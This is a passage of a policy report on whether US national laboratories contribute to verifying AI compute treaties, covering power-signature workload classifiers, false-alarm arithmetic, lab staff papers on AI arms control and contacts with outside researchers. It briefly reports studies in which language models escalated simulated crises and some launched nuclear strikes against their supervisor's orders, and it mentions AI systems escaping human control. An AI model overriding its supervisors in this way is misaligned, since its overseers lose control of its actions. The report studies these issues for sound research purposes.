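Oak Ridge worked with Sonoma State University in California on scheduling jobs so that a supercomputer could do more within a fixed power limit. Their first experiments used four small computers, each with two or four processor cores, and an ordinary plug-in meter that took one reading a second.

*Application Power Signature Analysis*, by Hsu, Combs and colleagues, recorded the power used in 88 runs of ten benchmarks and tried grouping the runs by all 63 combinations of six simple statistics. The minimum and median power together grouped the runs best, although the researchers judged this by eye. *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, by Combs, Nazor and colleagues, extended the collection to 255 recordings of 13 workloads, including an idle machine. For each of the 225 recordings from the two newest machines, the researchers trained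 a random forest on the other 224 and used it to identify the workload in the one left out. It was right more than 85% of the time.

This test was easier than it sounds because the training data included other runs of the same benchmark, often on the same machine. When the group sorted recordings by similarity without using labels, the sorting worked less well for recordings from two machines than for recordings from one. A verifier who learned what AI training looks like on one model of chip might therefore have to learn it again for the next model.

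DOE's catalogue lists the sponsor of both *Application Power Signature Analysis* (2014) and *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads* (2014) as "Work for Others", the older name for Strategic Partnership Projects. The client for the second was the Department of Defense. Outside agencies have thus paid a DOE laboratory for workload classification through this route.

Others have since reproduced the basic result. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* reports F1 scores of 98% and 85% for two versions of a standard benchmark suite, using only power measured from outside the computer. As in most of the laboratory studies, the classifier chose from a list of programs it had been trained on.

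### Programs that the classifier has not seen

A random forest trained on ten programs assigns one of those ten names to every job. It would have labelled a language model training run on Berkeley Lab's rack as whichever scientific program the run most resembled. Copos and Peisert acknowledge that they can identify only the programs used in training. They do not consider this a serious limitation, because at many centres between 10 and 50 applications make up 60–80% of the workload. Lewis, in *Log-Based Fingerprinting of HPC Applications*, found something similar on Argonne National Laboratory's Mira supercomputer, where the heaviest users and applications behaved predictably. Identifying common applications helps an administrator who wants an overview of the machine, but it is less useful to a verifier looking for a program that the classifier was not trained on.

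Peisert's 2010 test included one program, Hypre, for which the classifiers had no training data. The report's text and its table of results are inconsistent on whether any method identified it correctly, but Peisert notes that a correct answer could have come only by elimination or chance. Whalen and colleagues suggested a better approach, in which a centre would build a model of each authorised program, calculate how likely each model was to produce the observed messages, and raise an alarm if no likelihood passed a threshold. But their published scores cover only programs that the classifier had been trained on.

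Oak Ridge tested the idea on a much larger scale. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024) covers more than 60,000 jobs that ran on its Summit supercomputer in one year. The researchers grouped the jobs by the shape of their power use and trained a classifier that could either assign a job to a group or label it unknown. It recognised unknown cases with over 85% accuracy. The research was again meant to help manage energy, and the Office of Science paid for it.

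"Unknown" here means that the power profile is new, whereas a verifier wants to know whether the program is permitted. A forbidden program whose profile resembles a common one would pass as known, and a permitted program could raise an alarm if someone ran it in an unusual way.

In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues point out that the earlier signatures described a whole recording and couldn't recognise a new combination of familiar tasks. The team divided each of 388 recordings of 21 benchmarks into phases and tried to match every phase to a known program. An AI data centre would need something like this, since a chip may switch between training, testing and serving users within a day.

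### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a data centre runs 1,000 jobs and that ten of them are undeclared training. A classifier detects 95% of training jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The expected numbers of true and false alarms are

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 990 \times 0.05 = 49.5.$$

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct. Catching all ten violations would barely improve this, because most of the alarms come from the 990 jobs that violate nothing. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

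Running a second test with the same error rates on only the 59 flagged jobs would leave about nine true alarms and 2.5 false ones, if the two tests' errors were unrelated. A second power meter on the same cable would probably fail to distinguish the same pairs of programs as the first, so the second test should use different evidence, such as network traffic or a re-run of part of the job.

Copos and Peisert argue that their method suffers less from this problem than network security does, because a supercomputer runs a small set of programs that change slowly. That is a good reason to expect fewer false alarms per job, but the arithmetic above still applies to whatever false-alarm rate remains. In their experiments, running more programs at once reduced precision more than recall, so the classifier's errors were mostly false alarms.

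A laboratory can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, because an administrator loses only some time looking into the job and perhaps asking the user about it. Under a treaty, each alarm might lead to a request to examine code that the state considers secret. Fifty unfounded requests for every ten violations could damage the agreement, and a state that had cheated could cite them as evidence that the monitor was unreliable.

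### A trusted operator and a suspected one

The Berkeley Lab studies pass two of the three tests for work on verifying AI compute. They aimed to check what a user had told the laboratory the machine time was for, and they produced a method that a verifier could adapt. They fail the object test because they concern general scientific computing. The Oak Ridge studies fail that test too, and they also fail the aim test because they were about saving energy. None of the sponsors named above is an NNSA nonproliferation office.

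Who controlled the machine matters even more for a treaty. In the laboratory studies, the operator did the checking. Copos and Peisert could choose the rack, install the sensor themselves and run each program alone 50 times to collect examples. They had no reason to doubt the readings were genuine. Users could choose what to run, but they could not rewire the rack or replace the sensor.

Under a treaty, the prover would own the building, the chips and the power supply. The verifier would need examples of permitted work from the same kind of hardware, and would probably have to get them from the prover. It would also need evidence that the sensor was measuring the right cable and that no one had altered the data before the verifier received it. Baker and colleagues require methods to work even against states "determined to conceal non-compliance". They list suitable sensors and tamper-proof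 server enclosures among the things that still need to be designed or found.

In their study, Copos and Peisert excluded the possibility that a user might try to disguise a program. In his 2010 report, Peisert argued that changing one program to imitate another could slow it by a factor of ten or more, because supercomputer programs are finely tuned. He planned to test the method on programs like those an attacker might use, but the report contains no such test.

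The argument has some force for AI training. If disguising a 90-day run slowed it tenfold, the run would take 900 days, and a state might do better to build a secret data centre. But if the disguise reduced the speed by only 10%, the run would take 100 days, and a determined state would surely accept that. The argument therefore depends on the size of the slowdown, which none of these laboratory studies measured.

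Berkeley Lab's method worked best on large, demanding jobs, and agreements on AI would mostly concern jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months. In that respect, a treaty verifier would have an easier task than a supercomputer administrator. At one set of values every eight seconds, a 90-day run would produce 972,000 sets. A classifier that often misidentified the job from a single set could still identify the whole run correctly if its errors were scattered. More data would not help if the errors were systematic, as they were with CG, which Berkeley Lab's classifier nearly always mistook for something else.

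### From scientific programs to AI training

Research on classifying workloads has since begun to include machine learning. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released monitoring logs from jobs of known type, along with some basic classifiers, so that different groups could compare their methods on the same data. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023) examined the distinction between machine learning and simulation, which would matter to a verifier.

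*Minos* (2026) describes a system that groups programs by their power use and performance on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train most AI models. A cluster operator can then predict both for a new program from only a brief measurement. Across 18 programs, including machine learning, graph analysis and scientific computing, the average prediction error was 4% for power and 3% for performance.

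*Minos* is meant to help clusters that are short of power, but a verifier would need similar predictions. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to estimate how fully a cluster's chips can be used, and how much power they should draw, from the declared AI workload and the cluster's specifications. An error of 4% would be good enough for scheduling, but for a verifier checking a site with 10,000 chips, it would equal the power draw of about 400 chips. A cluster's operator can also measure the real program, whereas a prover might give the verifier a different one to measure.

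The detectors that Kimpson and others have built try to catch disguised training on AI chips, which the older laboratory studies did not, but they monitor smaller systems. Kimpson measured one chip, while Copos and Peisert monitored 36 computers with one sensor in a production rack, and Oak Ridge classified a year of jobs on one of the world's largest supercomputers. None of the studies described here tests a detector on a large AI cluster whose operator is trying to fool it.

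## Papers and meetings by laboratory staff on AI agreements

A few staff at other national laboratories have considered AI treaties, unlike the researchers who classified workloads at Berkeley Lab and Oak Ridge. Livermore's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) hosted workshops on AI and international security in 2018 and 2024. In 2025, staff at Sandia published a paper on AI talks with China, and staff at Los Alamos published one on what AI means for national defence. In June 2026, two researchers at Pacific Northwest made a case for AI arms control. Among these authors, only the two at Pacific Northwest call for checking how states use AI compute, and they would apply the checks only to military AI.

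The Livermore summaries and the Pacific Northwest paper carry notices that the views in them are not official. They are evidence of what individual staff and their guests think, but only weak evidence of the laboratories' plans.

### Doubts about verification at Livermore

In September 2018, CGSR ran a workshop with Technology for Global Security, mainly on whether advances in AI should change the US approach to nuclear deterrence. Agreements on AI were a side issue. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) reports that participants discussed how AI might help verify arms control agreements. They doubted that traditional arms control could contain AI, because the dual-use nature of most AI "would make verification nearly impossible".

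The summary does not explain this further, but presumably the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or guide a weapon, so an inspector would learn little about its purpose by examining it. This is a strong objection to an agreement on what states may use AI for, but a weaker one to a cap on the size of training runs, which would apply whatever the model was for. Chips are also dual-use, but an inspector can count them. The summary does not mention limits on compute.

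Compute was much more prominent at the January 2024 workshop, which drew over 50 people from government, the armed forces, universities, industry and think tanks in the United States and allied countries. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants saw compute mainly as a constraint on developers. Because it was expensive and scarce, panellists expected a few companies and countries to keep control of the most advanced models. This would help a verifier by leaving fewer sites to watch, although the workshop summary does not make that connection.

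Participants also complained that nobody could measure who was ahead in AI. They thought the usual figures, such as spending, publications, patents and new PhDs, could all be misleading. The summary's list of these figures omits the number of advanced chips a country has, which is one of the first things a verifier would want to know.

Members of a panel on AI governance suggested that committees in bodies such as the G7 or the Council of Europe could promote auditing, licensing or incident reporting, and that national rules would probably need some form of disclosure, licensing, provenance certification or auditing. An audit would check a developer's claims, but the summary does not describe what an auditor would examine or how one state could audit another. Members of another panel thought that knowing which groups had the money and skill to use AI would help with multilateral agreements,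 but they could not say how arms control would work in practice when many of those groups were outside any regulatory system.

The workshop's most concrete suggestion about treaties was to adapt existing ones, for example by extending the Biological Weapons Convention to cover AI issues. That convention would be an unpromising starting point for verification. In the Pacific Northwest paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite it as an example of how verification can fail, because decades of negotiation have not produced a formal system for verifying compliance. They attribute this to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the dual-use nature of most biological technology. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, because software is intangible and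 changes quickly.

Two web searches on 4 December 2026 found no later CGSR workshop on AI, but they did not cover the centre's own list of events, so there may well have been one. Livermore staff also take part in meetings that others host. For example, the programme for an April 2026 conference, by the nonproliferation research centre CNS (2026), lists a Livermore associate director on a panel about AI and nuclear and biological weapons.

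### Why the papers concentrate on military AI

All three papers by laboratory staff favour agreements on military AI over limits on AI in general, though for different reasons.

Sandia's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) traces the official US-China talks to November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI safety. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Afterwards the American side complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about American "restrictions and pressures", probably meaning export controls. The main result came in November 2024, when the two presidents agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

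That agreement would be very difficult to verify because each side would have to show the other how its nuclear command system works, which nuclear powers are extremely reluctant to do. Camp and Bachman call the agreement a breakthrough but do not discuss how either country could check that the other was keeping it.

When they wrote, in April 2025, the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. They set out four options for the next four years:

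- an official dialogue with China on military uses of AI
- a summit between the two presidents with AI on the agenda
- more unofficial dialogues, with industry and technical experts taking part
- closer work with the United Kingdom and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible

They suggest that the official dialogue should deal mainly with military uses because the president did not want regulation to burden American companies. They see some chance of progress, since China submitted a paper on regulating military AI to a United Nations arms control conference in 2021.

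In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos argue that a lead of several months in AI could give a country such a large strategic advantage that a rival might attack its AI infrastructure. They want states to agree on when such infrastructure is a legitimate target. They also support confidence-building measures on the deployment and capabilities of AI systems, and recommend exploring treaties on the use of AI by armed forces. They cover these proposals in a few sentences, call the measures imperfect, and do not say how a state would know that another was complying. But if fear of a rival's data centre could start a war, a trusted way to show what the data centre was doing would be valuable.

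Fujimoto and Benz wanted to avoid a dispute over commercial AI. They accept that regulators can measure and verify compute, but note that people disagree about limiting it for general-purpose models. Such limits could harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness, and could concentrate power. They think limits on military AI alone might be more acceptable.

They may be right about the politics, but a limit on military compute would be harder to verify than a general one. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and has agreed to use no more than 10,000 for military AI. If 5% of the other 90,000 secretly do military work, the military total rises to 14,500, which is 45% over the limit. Counting the country's chips would not reveal this, because the total would be the same. The verifier would have to monitor all 100,000 and find out whom each job was for. Workload classification would help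 little, since training a model to recognise tanks probably draws much the same power as training one to recognise tractors.

The definition of military AI adds to the difficulty, because Fujimoto and Benz include any system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. They note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. A company could therefore train a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre, and the model would become military AI a year later when an army adopted it. Either the verifier would have had to monitor that data centre from the start, or the limit would not apply to the model's training.

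### The proposal to monitor military compute

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) authors come from arms control and AI research, the two fields they want to bring together. Jacob Benz is a nuclear engineer and a contact for the laboratory's course on arms control, according to PNNL's *Arms Control Course*. Ted Fujimoto is the corresponding author of the paper, which was accepted as a poster (PNNL, 2026) at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI research conferences. The paper is an argument for research and reports no experiments.

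As an example from nuclear verification, the paper describes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from the outside. They carried different warheads, so specialists developed equipment that told them apart by their neutron emissions while disrupting operations as little as possible. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing similar exists for AI, because no physical measurement can show in advance whether a model will do something harmful, and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not mature enough to convince experts in general.

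This is a fair description of the difficulty with models, but compute is more hopeful. Kimpson's current sensor also tells apart two activities that look alike from outside, using a physical signal the chip emits anyway. The missile inspectors had an easier task, because they had to tell apart two known objects and neither side could stop a warhead from emitting neutrons.

Under Fujimoto and Benz's proposal for verification, states would first have to define which capabilities they want to prohibit. They would then agree which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as model weights, code, training data and logs, in a way that protects their secrets. Several parties would carry out the checks together, whereas under current AI commitments developers largely check themselves. Fujimoto and Benz also want safeguards that resist tampering and infrastructure to monitor and verify how much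 compute participating countries use to develop military AI. They compare this infrastructure to nuclear monitoring, but do not say whether it would rely on power sensors, features in the chips or inspectors.

Limits on compute would be worth verifying only if they reduced the risk. The authors hypothesise that the link between compute and specific risks is stronger for military AI than for AI in general. To test this, they propose measuring how the amount of compute affects capabilities relevant to autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

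Some of their evidence suggests that the link could be weak. To show that AI might escalate a conflict, they cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five off-the-shelf language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated to some extent, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In simulations in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Companies had trained these models for general use, so a limit on the compute that armed forces use for training would not have affected any of them.

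Efficiency gains are another problem for compute limits. Camp and Bachman write that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that matched American alternatives but needed less computing power. If such gains continue, dangerous capabilities will require less compute, and negotiators will have to keep lowering the limit. Verification would then have to cover smaller amounts of compute, which are easier to hide.

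Fujimoto and Benz write that a system for verifying weapons between rivals would need a computing architecture that every participant trusted with sensitive measurements, which would be unprecedented both technically and diplomatically. Scher and Thiergart see much the same difficulty in the trusted cluster. Fujimoto and Benz also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. They see the February 2026 expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, as a sign of how reluctant states are to be open about their weapons.

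In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. For example, a state could tell others about its military AI research. That would require less verification than a cap, but other states would have limited confidence in a statement they couldn't check. They also want regular meetings between AI researchers and arms control specialists, modelled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

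### What role the laboratories would play

Camp and Bachman think US-China dialogue on AI has too little technical expertise, and they want the laboratories, particularly Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center (CMC), to host dialogues with a technical focus. They cite a 2024 report that counted eight unofficial US-China dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of them specifically about the safety and governance of the most advanced models. Some of the eight included officials (Track 1.5) and others did not (Track 2). Most participants came from foreign policy or the military.

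The CMC has worked on science diplomacy since 1994 and has experience monitoring and verifying treaties. In the 1990s it brought together American and Russian scientists to discuss arms control. Camp and Bachman suggest that it could recruit participants for AI dialogues, choose topics and chair the discussions "as a neutral third party". They also suggest that it could identify military uses of AI that both governments would be willing to discuss, and use its knowledge of organisations such as the IAEA to study whether an international body for governing AI would be in the American interest.

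Calling the CMC "neutral" seems optimistic, since Chinese participants would presumably treat an American weapons laboratory as part of the US government. That need not rule Sandia out as a host, because the Russian scientists of the 1990s also came from a rival nuclear power. The CMC's technical reputation is probably a better argument for it than its neutrality.

The Sandia paper does not discuss checking compute. It mentions treaty verification only as part of the CMC's history, and computing power only in connection with DeepSeek. It comes closest when it discusses the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics of that idea object, among other things, that AI is intangible. Camp and Bachman do not give the obvious reply that data centres are tangible.

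Even so, the technical dialogue they want would suit the subject well. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security for more than five years. One useful result is a shared glossary of AI terms. Engineers could do similar work on compute, such as agreeing how to count chips of different speeds or what records a data centre should keep, long before either government accepted a limit. The proposal does not show that the CMC has hosted any such dialogue. Nobody has searched its later activities for one, so it may have hosted one since.

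The Los Alamos authors see the laboratories mainly as users of AI. They argue that the United States plans its weapons decades ahead on assumptions about how fast science advances, and that AI has made those assumptions unreliable. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. Meanwhile, one AI system for modelling weather reported a 45,000-fold speedup over conventional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware improvements alone would have needed

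$$1.5 \times \log_2 45{,}000 \approx 23 \text{ years}$$

to achieve the same gain. Generous and colleagues use weather as a stand-in for the simulations behind modern weapons. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

Their other main argument is about cost. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking codes, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents an attempt, running the agents would make sense even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's. The argument applies only to problems where proposed solutions are cheap to check. They call this checking "verification", a use of the word unrelated to treaties.

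The authors think adversaries may already be running agents in this way, or soon will be. Their main near-term proposal is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power for the nuclear weapons laboratories to run large numbers of agents themselves. Staff would use it to discover what threats AI could create and to develop new defences. The authors also want the laboratories to give clearer warnings about how AI will change threats, and to reorganise their work around AI, led by a dedicated unit that the existing bureaucracy cannot slow down. Their proposals do not include verification, although earlier in the paper they credit arms control as part of the successful response to nuclear weapons.

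The paper calls for monitoring AI systems that might escape human control. The authors suggest studying such systems on a computer with no outside connections and preparing teams to respond if one escapes. These measures would not help one state check another's claims about its data centres.

Their argument nevertheless matters for verification because it suggests that verifiers should watch something other than training, or at least not only training. An agent searching for a weapon design runs on a finished model, so a cap on training runs would not restrict it, and Kimpson's detector would classify the work as permitted inference. To catch it, a verifier would need to know what the agents were working on, and that information is in the prompts and outputs a state would most want to protect. A limit on the total number of chips would at least restrict how many agents a state could run.

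### Where the papers and workshops fall on the scale

A paper on AI treaties that doesn't cover checking compliance fails the aim test, so this report leaves it off the scale of engagement.

| Source | Laboratory and form | What it contains on verification | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasser and colleagues | Livermore, workshop summary, 2018 | Doubt that anyone could verify limits on AI | Mention |
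| Buchanan and colleagues | Livermore, workshop summary, 2024 | Auditing and licensing, with no method of checking | None |
| Camp and Bachman | Sandia, paper, 2025 | Treaty verification as part of the CMC's history | None |
| Generous and colleagues | Los Alamos, paper, 2025 | Treaties on military AI, with no method of checking | None |
| Fujimoto and Benz | Pacific Northwest, paper, 2026 | A call to monitor and verify military compute | Policy paper |

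Two of these placements are debatable. The 2018 workshop was a meeting, but "mention" seems a fairer label because its summary gives only two sentences to verifying limits on AI. The 2024 discussion of auditing could also count as a mention, since an audit is a kind of check. A CMC dialogue on how to verify compute limits would clearly count as a meeting.

This list is probably incomplete. It comes from general web searches, and nobody has systematically searched OSTI (DOE's catalogue of research reports) or the publications of Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge. Staff at those laboratories may also have written about AI agreements. Internally funded projects would be especially easy to miss, because they may produce nothing public until they end. Two Los Alamos offices, one for AI in national security and one for international studies, paid for the Los Alamos paper, so at least one laboratory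 has put its own money into this general area.

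## Contacts between the laboratories and AI governance researchers

Fujimoto and Benz urge AI researchers and arms control specialists to work together. For such work on AI compute, the laboratories' counterparts would be a small group of people at think tanks, universities, nonprofits and start-ups. As of October 2026, that group's three main reports list no author from a national laboratory, and the published accounts of its workshops name no speaker from one. The publicly known contacts are mostly indirect.

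### The field outside government

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field of AI verification to a 2020 paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. The researchers wanted specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable.

The three main reports come from different institutions. Baker and colleagues wrote theirs mainly at RAND, and Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, was led from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and had the largest team, with 27 authors. They think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and covering more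 compute would take one to three years of intense effort.

The RAND and Oxford teams disagree about how far a verifier could rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six layers of verification, each able in principle to confirm compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be useful in open settings such as academic research, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. A state could hide a violation from anyone in the whistleblower programme, choose loyal staff, or threaten their families. People who have worked on secret programmes at a weapons laboratory could probably say something useful about this.

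The laboratories might also help with a problem that several computer security experts described to Baker and colleagues in interviews, which is that AI verification differs from the threats they usually study. A company worried about hackers can normally trust someone, such as the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the cloud provider. Under a treaty, all of them might be helping the state to cheat. Nuclear inspectors, however, are used to working at sites that the other side controls.

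Engineers have begun to build some of what the reports describe. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is assembling a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and re-runs parts of the chips' work. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 chips so that a red team can try to defeat it.

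In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wrote that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The figure is rough and would be higher if it included everyone who comments on drafts or attends a workshop.

#### Who pays

Much of the money comes from philanthropists. RAND's supporters include Good Ventures, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on "FlexHEGs", tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside an AI chip and check or restrict what it does. In 2025 Longview announced a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms, some of which have purposes other than verification.

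These grants total between $6.1 million and $14.1 million. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 24 to 56 years of one engineer's work, which is about what one would expect in a field of 50 people. Spending the money this way would leave little for equipment. IFP writes that a rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions.

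Amodo writes that a government pays for the red team at Lucid's testbed, and that the team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Amodo does not name the government or the team, so national laboratory staff could conceivably be involved.

### Laboratory names in the main reports

Any laboratory staff who helped with the field's main reports might be named as authors or thanked for advice. The table below covers the three reports and two papers from 2026 that apply experience from nuclear safeguards or arms control to AI. One paper is by Fujimoto and Benz. In the other, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA uses.

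| Source | Authors | Authors at a national laboratory | People thanked for advice or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | 0 | 36 |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Krawec, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fujimoto and Benz, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The only laboratory authors are two at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who wrote their own paper. The three main reports have 32 authors in total, including Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each worked on two. Thirty of the 32 list an affiliation, and none lists a national laboratory, which is good evidence that the laboratories had no formal part in writing the reports.

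It is much weaker evidence about advice, because none of the acknowledgements lists the employers of the people thanked. The three reports name 95 different people as authors or advisers and give no affiliation for 65 of them. Looking up all 65 might turn up a laboratory scientist. Baker and colleagues also held 18 interviews with experts whose names they keep confidential. A laboratory employee who read a draft might have asked not to be thanked, for instance to avoid implying an official view.

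The three reports' lists of authors and advisers overlap a good deal. Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher each co-wrote at least one of the reports and are listed as authors or advisers on the others. They and Christina Krawec also commented on *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which examines whether a state could hide AI chips under the sea. The group is so small that most members would probably know of any laboratory scientist who regularly took part, so interviewing Baker, Harack or Scher would be a quicker way to find such a scientist than searching more papers.

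### The Berkeley and AVID workshops

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, initiated a two-day workshop on AI treaty verification in downtown Berkeley. Naci Cankaya, who took part, put the number of participants at about 40 in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account that appeared a week later.

The exact date of the workshop is uncertain. Cankaya quotes a speech from January 2025, so the workshop took place after that. Cankaya also expected to publish a technical paper on network taps within the month. If this was *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which came out in 2026, the workshop probably took place in late 2025 or 2026.

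The participants mostly agreed on the design of a first working system. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them with devices added to the existing data centre. A separate cluster would analyse the data and could send out only a limited amount of information. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

For small demonstrations of the network taps, the participants considered programmable network cards, which are easier to use in experiments, and FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task), which offer better security. They also discussed a conflict between the taps and the strictest security standards for AI developers, which involve encrypting the traffic that a tap would need to read.

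They disagreed about whether a tested, ready-to-use system would change political leaders' decisions. Some thought it would remove the most common argument for racing ahead, that a rival would cheat on any agreement. Others replied that governments currently consider faster AI development worth the risk, and that verification alone would not change this.

Cankaya describes the participants as independent researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks, academic institutions and nonprofits, and mentions neither national laboratories nor government. But Cankaya names nobody, and some laboratory scientists also hold university posts, so a scientist from Berkeley Lab, in the same city, could have attended as an academic. Cankaya ends by asking more people to join, including "arms control and treaty verification veterans", which suggests that the field had too few of them.

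The Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AVID) workshop was larger and more technical. It took place on 17 May 2026 alongside IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the co-host FAR.AI, puts attendance at over 100 researchers and engineers. This is at least twice IFP's estimate of the size of the whole field, presumably because many attendees work mainly on computer security.

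Much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a company is serving the model the auditor tested, and the company could use it to detect tampering. Participants thought this was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A verifier could not use such a proof to determine how many chips a state has. Among directions for future research, the summary lists proving how much computation went into training.

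Three of the sessions were closer to the laboratories' own work or to a treaty:

- Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. Sandia's seals serve a similar purpose for nuclear equipment.
- Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed measuring the power signatures of AI chips to classify workloads without revealing secrets. Berkeley Lab and Oak Ridge had tried similar methods on scientific programs.
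- Baker proposed challenging chips to prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it. A chip whose memory is full of data the verifier chose has no room for an undeclared model.

FAR.AI's summary names 11 speakers and discussion leaders, none of them from a national laboratory. That says little about the audience. Suppose that five of 100 participants came from laboratories and that the organisers chose 11 speakers at random. The chance of choosing none of the five would be

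$$\frac{\binom{95}{11}}{\binom{100}{11}} \approx 0.55.$$

Organisers do not choose speakers at random, of course. But a few laboratory engineers could easily have attended without appearing in the summary.

In mid-2025, FAR.AI organised a conference in Washington with RAND and two other think tanks. It had sessions on verification and on governance tools built into chips. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) lists 24 speakers with their affiliations, and none worked at a national laboratory at the time. One of them, Congressman Bill Foster, was a physicist at Fermilab, one of DOE's 17 laboratories, before he entered politics. He spoke about confidential computing and the regulation of advanced models. Fermilab studies particle physics, so his career is not evidence of a link with the laboratories' nuclear verification work. The organisers kept the names of other participants private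 and asked those present not to reveal who had attended.

### Talks, shared institutions and career moves

The most specific individual contact on record is a talk Krawec gave at Brookhaven National Laboratory on 26 June 2025 about how the IAEA collects and analyses public information for nuclear safeguards. The agency's database gathers news reports, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries and use them in annual reviews of each state's nuclear programme.

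Krawec later recommended a public version of the same tool for AI, which could include shipping data on computing hardware. Krawec rates this the most feasible of the three tools the paper discusses in detail, because independent researchers could build it without any state's permission. The tool closest to checking AI compute is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low, because an international body would need the power to demand the inventory.

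Krawec therefore applied the subject of the Brookhaven talk to AI. But the talk's title mentions only nuclear safeguards, and there is no sign that the audience discussed AI compute. Krawec's paper lists a private company and a fellowship as affiliations, but no laboratory.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) is another possible point of contact between the laboratories and AI governance researchers. Yanliang Pan of CNS co-wrote the Oxford report, and a Livermore associate director was on the programme for the centre's April 2026 conference. The two may not have met, and the associate director's panel was not about compute. But because CNS works with both groups, it could introduce them more easily than either could approach the other alone.

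The outside researchers also read at least some of the laboratories' nuclear work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2017 Livermore report by Toivanen on verification of the 1987 missile treaty. Harack and colleagues cite it too, to argue that new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options, and that specialists had worked on the technology at significant scale for years before the treaty needed it. In the other direction, Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through compute, and Baker and colleagues thank Girish Sastry, among others. These links could all exist without direct contact between the laboratories and the outside researchers.

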